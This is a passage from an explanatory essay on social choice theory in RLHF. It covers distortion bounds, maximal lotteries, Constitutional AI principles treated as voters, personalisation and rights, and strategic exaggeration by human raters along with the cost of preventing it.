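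If each rater compares only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly β/2. With β = 5, the exact bound is 2.5, so for some group of users the best model would be 2.5 times as good as the one the method produces. For large β, the Borda count's worst case is at least about twice this bound, and it could grow as fast as β². When the trained model has to stay close to the original one, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the developer doesn't draw the two outputs in each pair independently, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited.

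These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how much welfare an ordinary group of users loses. But more comparisons of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the bounds already assume an unlimited number of raters. More information from each rater can help. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one output worth 2 units to everyone and another worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would prefer the first. A single comparison per rater can't distinguish a divided group like this from an indifferent one, since both split evenly. Under some further assumptions about people's preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough.

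### Choosing at random

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the outputs that no other set beats on average. To compare two lotteries, we draw an output from each and ask what share of raters prefer the first. In Mishra's table, the maximal lottery gives P 50%, Q 40% and R 10%. Each of the three outputs wins exactly half of the comparisons against this lottery on average, so a group has no majority reason to replace it. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always picks it.

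Nash learning from human feedback trains a chat model towards such a lottery. It estimates how often people prefer one output to another, instead of fitting rewards, and trains the model to do as well as possible against any rival model. The result is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two models. In theory, this method has the lowest distortion Gölz and colleagues found possible, about β/2, even when the model has to stay close to the original.

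In the experiment with colours, Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained a model with a related method. It output blue almost every time, whether or not green was on the list. When the simulated raters' preferences formed a Condorcet cycle, it output each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model output one arbitrary colour. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also cite a 2020 result by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only random rule to satisfy versions of Arrow's main criteria.

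Liu and colleagues argue that this approach preserves minority views, but it does so only when no output beats all the others. For the question about eating meat, the maximal lottery always gives the direct answer, which 45% of raters like least. RLHF gives the balanced answer, which is the better compromise by the earlier argument for the Borda count. A random rule may also give users a different view each time they ask, which can be a nuisance. Near-copies are still a problem, because adding one can change the lottery even though adding an exact copy doesn't.

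*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that aims to reflect groups in proportion to their size. A model could also give each user several outputs to choose from. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that a model offering k outputs can achieve a win rate of k/(k + 1) against any model that offers one. This win rate is one half with one output, as in Nash learning, and two thirds with two. Users have to read more than one answer, but nobody has to choose a single answer for the whole group.

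### Who rates, and what they compare

Even a very good rule can only combine the preferences it receives. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) sets out the other choices a developer has to make. Its co-authors include Holliday and Pacuit, who designed Split Cycle. The paper is a research agenda, so it presents options and leaves the choice among them open.

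Developers must first choose whose feedback to collect. They have often recruited raters through online labour platforms. Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing a representative sample of the people the system affects, as some governments do for citizens' assemblies. The people affected could also elect representatives or let someone they trust give feedback for them.

A developer also has to decide what to ask raters. Conitzer and colleagues want feedback that is natural to give, reveals people's values and can be used in training. Comments in a text box meet the first two conditions but were hard to use in training when the paper was written. The researchers suggest letting raters choose among formats, such as comparisons, rankings, ratings or approval of several outputs.

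Developers can also choose what counts as an alternative. Raters could judge whole conversations or general principles instead of single outputs. For a disputed question, they could choose a short list of answers that together represent the main views, and the model could present all of them.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude, as Maskin did, that a group must weaken independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. This leaves many rules to choose from. In their example with 23 voters, the Borda count, instant runoff and a method that discards the narrowest win in a cycle each produce a different winner.

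### Written principles as voters

Some developers combine comparisons with written principles. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, Anthropic introduced feedback in which raters judged outputs by whether they were helpful, honest and harmless. Its later method, Constitutional AI, starts from a written list of principles. A language model revises its own outputs to fit the principles, and a model then compares pairs of outputs by the same principles. These comparisons train a reward model just as human raters' comparisons would.

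This shifts the social choice problem to the principles. Somebody has to choose them, and Conitzer and colleagues quote the method's designers as saying that they did so "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. The principles can also conflict over a particular output, so Hollender and Kraiczy treat each one as a voter. With only two or three voters, unanimity is common, so failures of the Pareto principle matter more. In such a failure, an output that is both less helpful and more harmful than another could still get a higher reward.

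Siththaranjan and colleagues tested how a reward model combines the preferences of two such voters, using a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had judged half of the pairs of outputs by helpfulness and honesty, and the other half by harmlessness. The table shows how often each reward model preferred a harmful output to a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving. It also shows how often each reward model agreed with raters about which of two outputs was more helpful.

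| Comparisons used | Preferred the harmful output | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model was nearly as good as the first at judging helpfulness, but it preferred the harmful output in a quarter of cases. Nobody had chosen that balance between the two principles. It came from pooling the comparisons without recording which principle each rater had applied.

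Siththaranjan and colleagues then fitted a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single reward, and the range is wide where the two principles disagree. When they judged outputs by the low end of the range, one version preferred the harmful output only 13.4% of the time and still agreed with raters on helpfulness in 66.2% of cases. This works like a partial veto, since an output needs a reasonable score on both principles to do well.

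Hollender and Kraiczy suggest changing the comparisons instead. They show that, under some further assumptions, a linear reward model satisfies the Pareto principle if the pairs differ equally often in every direction and by the same amount. In the earlier example, this would mean including many more pairs that differ in warmth. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail, and real outputs are unlikely to be spread so evenly. But a developer has much more control over which pairs to compare than a town has over its voters' opinions.

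## One assistant for many users: private choices and strategic answers

However a developer combines its raters' preferences, the usual result is one model that answers everybody. Mishra argued from Sen's theorem that no such model can respect every user's private preferences, and concluded that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". The argument is meant to hold even if the raters represent the users perfectly. It rests on an example in which two raters, here called Tess and Umar, compare three statements about a political party:

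| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tess | It's complicated | The party is fascist | The party is not fascist |
| Umar in Mishra's text | The party is not fascist | It's complicated | The party is fascist |
| Umar in a repaired version | The party is fascist | The party is not fascist | It's complicated |

In Mishra's story, Tess strongly opposes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal her politics, while Umar would rather defend the party than stay neutral. Mishra lets Umar decide between "fascist" and "complicated", and between "not fascist" and "complicated". Under these rights, the group ranks "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" last.

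This doesn't conflict with the Pareto principle, although Mishra says it does. Tess and Umar agree only in preferring "complicated" to "fascist", and the group's ranking also places "complicated" higher. The model can say that the party is not fascist without violating a right or a unanimous preference.

Giving Umar the right to decide both pairs is probably a mistake, because minimal liberalism requires that two people have rights, and Mishra's reason for the first right concerns Tess's privacy. The result is the same if Tess decides the first pair, because she also prefers "complicated" to "fascist".

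The example produces a cycle if Umar has the ranking in the last row. He now agrees with Tess about the party but cares most about getting a straight answer. Tess's right puts "complicated" above "fascist", Umar's right puts "not fascist" above "complicated", and both prefer "fascist" to "not fascist". The cycle is the same as in the book example, with "complicated" in place of nobody reading the book.

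Even the repaired example supports less than Mishra claims. Sen's theorem guarantees a conflict only at some profiles, but Mishra infers that any model trained with RLHF "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension". In the repaired example, the model could give Umar his first choice by calling the party fascist, and then only Tess would have a complaint.

### Whether a shared answer is private

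A more basic problem is that "fascist" and "complicated" differ in what every user of the model reads. Sen's rights cover alternatives that differ only in one person's private affairs, and Mishra uses the same definition. Tess has a good claim to keep her politics to herself, but the model doesn't reveal them by answering a stranger's question. The choice between the two statements is more like the town's choice between a bridge and a ferry than Dan's choice of wall colour.

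RLHF couldn't give Tess such a right anyway if it counts all raters equally. Suppose she prefers "complicated" to "fascist", Umar prefers the reverse, and she gets her way. If they exchange rankings, anonymity requires the group to still rank "complicated" above "fascist", but Tess's right requires the opposite, because she now prefers "fascist". So even one such right violates anonymity, without assuming the Pareto principle. A model can respect private choices only if its output depends on who is choosing.

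### Settings for each user

Mishra recommended building a family of models for particular groups and tasks. One example is a classroom assistant whose user doesn't want to encounter language they consider racist. If each student can make this choice for their own conversations, an alternative becomes a list of what each student's assistant says, instead of a single answer. Two lists that differ in one entry differ only in what one student reads, which fits Sen's definition much better.

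Whether this removes the conflict depends on what the students care about. If they care only about their own assistants, each can have their favourite setting and nobody has reason to object. But suppose Tess likes cautious answers, Umar likes blunt ones, and each wants the other to have the same kind. Each gets 1 unit of welfare from having their preferred setting and 2 units if the other has it too.

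| Tess's assistant | Umar's assistant | Tess's welfare | Umar's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Blunt | 1 | 1 |
| Blunt | Cautious | 2 | 2 |
| Cautious | Cautious | 3 | 0 |
| Blunt | Blunt | 0 | 3 |

Tess does better with cautious answers and Umar with blunt ones, whatever the other chooses. So they end up in the first row, although both would prefer the second. With individual settings, Tess and Umar are in the same position as Prude and Lewd when each had his own copy of the book. Most people would probably accept this inefficiency, since neither user has much of a claim to choose how the other's assistant talks.

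Some preferences about what other people receive have a much stronger claim to be counted than others. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, calls all such preferences "nosy" and describes them as ubiquitous in AI systems. Its examples include wanting to keep other people's personal data private and not wanting anyone else to see instructions for building a bomb. In content moderation, one user's wish for free expression can conflict with another's wish for a safe environment.

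People can have "nosy" preferences for very different reasons. Prude objects to Lewd's reading in itself, while someone who objects to bomb instructions worries that the reader will harm other people. Those people's safety isn't the reader's private affair, so a liberal has no reason to leave the choice to the reader. But both objections look the same in the training data, where a rater rejects an output without giving a reason.

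Personalisation therefore assigns rights. The developer fixes some answers for everyone, lets each user decide others, and has to justify where it draws the line. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, argues that a non-negotiable floor should come first, and accepts that this rules out a vast array of preferences people really have. Such a floor is easy to defend for bomb instructions, but it is harder to say whether it should cover the statements about the party, which some users may see as a matter of tone and others as slander.

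Developers may also have reasons to limit what users choose for themselves. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what users read and reinforce their existing views. A user who is sure that the party is fascist might like an assistant that always agrees, but whether the description is accurate doesn't depend on who is asking.

### Inferring what a user wants

Many personalisation methods don't ask users to choose a setting. Some sort raters into groups, by demographics or by how they rate, and fit a reward model to each group. Others estimate each user's tastes from a few of their preferences. As Halpern and colleagues explain, one user provides too little data to train a separate model, so these methods describe everybody by a few shared dimensions and estimate each person's position on them.

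Umar exercises a right when he selects blunt answers, but if the developer's software infers that he would like them, it has made the choice for him. The town clerk did much the same to Bob by inferring from his rankings that he had given up his right to stay single.

The inference can also be wrong. In an example from Stanford's textbook, a smart pantry infers a preference for Doritos from someone who takes them whenever they are available. That person may want to eat better and be acting out of habit. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that personalisation assumes people have preferences to model, but raters may have no real opinion about a pair of outputs, or may form one only when asked. Letting users change their settings would help with both problems, because they could at least correct a bad guess.

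### Answers that everyone has to share

Some outputs can't be tailored to each user. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, has to show all readers the same note. It models each rating as depending partly on the note's general quality and partly on whether the rater and the note lean the same way politically. It then selects notes by their estimated quality alone.

Suppose three quarters of the raters lean one way and a quarter lean the other. A note that favours the majority has a quality of 0.1. Raters on its side add 0.6 to that and the rest subtract 0.6, so its average rating is 0.4. A neutral note has a quality of 0.3, which is also its average rating. A simple average would select the slanted note, but Community Notes ranks the neutral one higher. This gives minorities some protection without giving anyone a right. It works only if some note appeals to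 both sides.

A developer can also guarantee every user a minimum level of welfare under a single model. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, calculated how different models would affect 2,387 people who had compared language model outputs. Both RLHF and a model that maximised total welfare left some of these people worse off than choosing between outputs at random would have. A welfare floor prevented this but lowered average welfare, mainly because accommodating the preferences of a small number of people made everyone else worse off.

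### How a rater gains by exaggerating

A rater who helps train a shared model may have a reason to lie about which setting they want, unlike a user who cares only about their own assistant. In the earlier example of a model that gives students advice about college, suppose 100 raters with the same personal Bradley–Terry formulas as before compare an answer that mentions Pell Grants with one that doesn't.

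| Raters | Welfare from the information | How often they choose it if honest | How often if everyone exaggerates fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1 | 99.3% | 100% |
| 80 | −0.1 | 37.8% | 0% |
| All 100 | +0.12 on average | 50.07% | 20% |

If everyone is honest, the answer with the information narrowly wins, so a model that always gives the answer with the higher reward will mention the grants. But if one of the 80 rejects the information every time, instead of 62% of the time, that answer's share falls to 49.7% and the model stops mentioning them. The dishonest rater gains 0.1, and the average user loses 0.12. The developer would struggle to detect this, since an honest rater could have made any one of those choices.

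Exaggeration works because inconsistent choices carry information about strength of preference. If everyone exaggerates, only the head-count is left.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version for linear rewards. They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two outputs, with the same mix of choices in training and in use. If raters choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, each rater always gains by exaggerating a little more, so no amount of exaggeration is optimal. If raters can only pick a side, they have no reason to misreport, but the developer learns nothing about how strong their preferences are.

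With three or more outputs, raters may gain by lying even when they can only say which outputs they prefer. For the question about eating meat, the balanced answer beat the direct answer by 245 Borda points to 210, although 55% of raters put the direct answer first. These raters could pretend to prefer a refusal to the balanced answer. Each percentage point of raters who do this takes one point from the balanced answer, so the direct answer wins if more than 35% of all raters do it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes more generally that raters become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers, and extends this to users and people who test models for flaws.

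A single rater can do much more damage under some methods designed for raters who disagree. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied one that estimates each rater's preferences separately and then maximises average welfare. Their construction is easier to follow with 11 raters and two outputs:

| | Accuracy | Mentions of a charity | Formality |
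|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Second output | 0 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

Ten raters each get 0.1 units of welfare from each unit of accuracy and care about nothing else. The eleventh gets 1 unit of welfare from each unit of charity mentions and nothing from other features. The first output is worth 10 in total and the second only 0.1. But if the eleventh rater claims to get 1 unit of welfare from each unit of formality and nothing from other features, the second output appears to be worth 10.1. The method then selects it, although nobody values formality. The lie succeeds because the rater is allowed to claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's.

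Raters can exploit methods that protect the worst-off rater by telling a different lie. In another of their examples, a rater pretends to dislike a feature that she doesn't care about. This makes her look like the worst-off person under the fair choice, so the method switches to an output that raises her welfare from 0.5 to 0.75.

### What it costs to prevent lying

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if a training method never lets a rater gain by misreporting, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of raters. They prove this by turning the training method into a voting rule and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, a method that always picks one output and never rewards lying must either follow one fixed rater or choose only between two fixed outputs.

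Suppose there are 100 raters and the method always picks the first rater's favourite output. That output is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others. The other 99 share a different favourite, which is worth 1 to each of them and nearly 1 to her. The method then produces a total value of about 1 when nearly 100 was available.

Choosing the rater at random doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose each of the 100 raters has a different favourite but the same close second choice. That second choice is worth nearly 100 in total, but a randomly chosen rater would never pick it.

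Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that, under an extra assumption, comes close to preventing lies. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of an output, then takes the median for each feature instead of the average. Suppose three raters value warmth at −1, 0.2 and 1. If the third claims to value it at 100, the average rises from about 0.07 to 33, but the median stays at 0.2. The full method also allows for errors in the estimates by preparing for the least favourable values that fit the data.

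The extra assumption is that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. This fails if, for example, more detailed answers are unavoidably less warm. Even when the assumption holds, a rater may gain a little by lying because the developer sees only a limited number of comparisons. The upper bound on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the developer needs about four times as many from a rater to halve the bound.

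Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the method approaches the highest possible average welfare as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. This requires the median value of each feature to approach the average, which happens when opinions are spread evenly around the average but not in general. In the Pell Grant example, the median is −0.1 however many raters there are, so the method would leave the grants out even though the average is +0.12. The method resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, which is sometimes the most important information.

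Wojtowicz and colleagues used people's real choices in four areas to estimate how much is lost by using a method that resists lies. Their main example of such a method answers each question as a randomly chosen rater would want. A rater's answers then matter only when the method follows that rater, so raters gain nothing by lying. A single model can reproduce the average effect by randomising its outputs. The loss below is a share of the best possible improvement over choosing at random.

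| Choices | Welfare lost |
|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which language model output is better | 26.0% |
| Which organisation should get donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom to save in trolley problems | 41.8% |

These losses are far below the worst case, in which the method achieves almost none of the possible improvement. They were larger where majorities were narrower. They were calculated from preferences people had already given, so they don't measure how much raters lie or how much harm the lies do. A developer that expects honest raters would give up about a quarter of the attainable improvement in language model outputs to prevent lying that may not occur.

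### Paid raters and Maskin's theorem

Maskin's theorem on Nash implementation assumes that people know one another's preferences and care about the outcome. Raters who work separately for an online platform usually don't know one another's preferences. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) replaces Maskin's condition with Bayesian monotonicity for people who know only their own preferences. Nobody seems to have applied Maskin's theorem directly to RLHF.

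Paid raters may not care about the outcome either. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes a typical way to motivate them. Ninety people on the platform Prolific each completed nine tasks, two of which were hidden checks with known answers. Those who got both checks right earned a bonus, and they were also more accurate on the other seven tasks.

The bonus rewards care and doesn't depend on how the trained model behaves, so a rater who wants only the money has no reason to push the model towards the direct answer or the balanced one. But hidden checks need an agreed correct answer, and the question about eating meat has none. If a developer used such questions as checks, raters could earn the bonus by guessing the developer's opinion. Among paid raters, carelessness and conformity therefore seem more likely than manipulation.

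Maskin's assumptions better fit an organised group, such as activists who rate a public chat model's answers and know one another's views. If all the raters were like this, his theorem would apply, and no mechanism could guarantee the Borda winner in every equilibrium.

Methods that resist lying can also fail Maskin's demand that every equilibrium be good. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* notes that a median rule can have dishonest equilibria even though no one can gain by lying. Suppose all the raters like warm answers, but each says the opposite because they expect the others to. With three or more raters, no one can change the median alone, so no one gains by switching to the truth. The developer then trains a cold model that none of the raters wanted.
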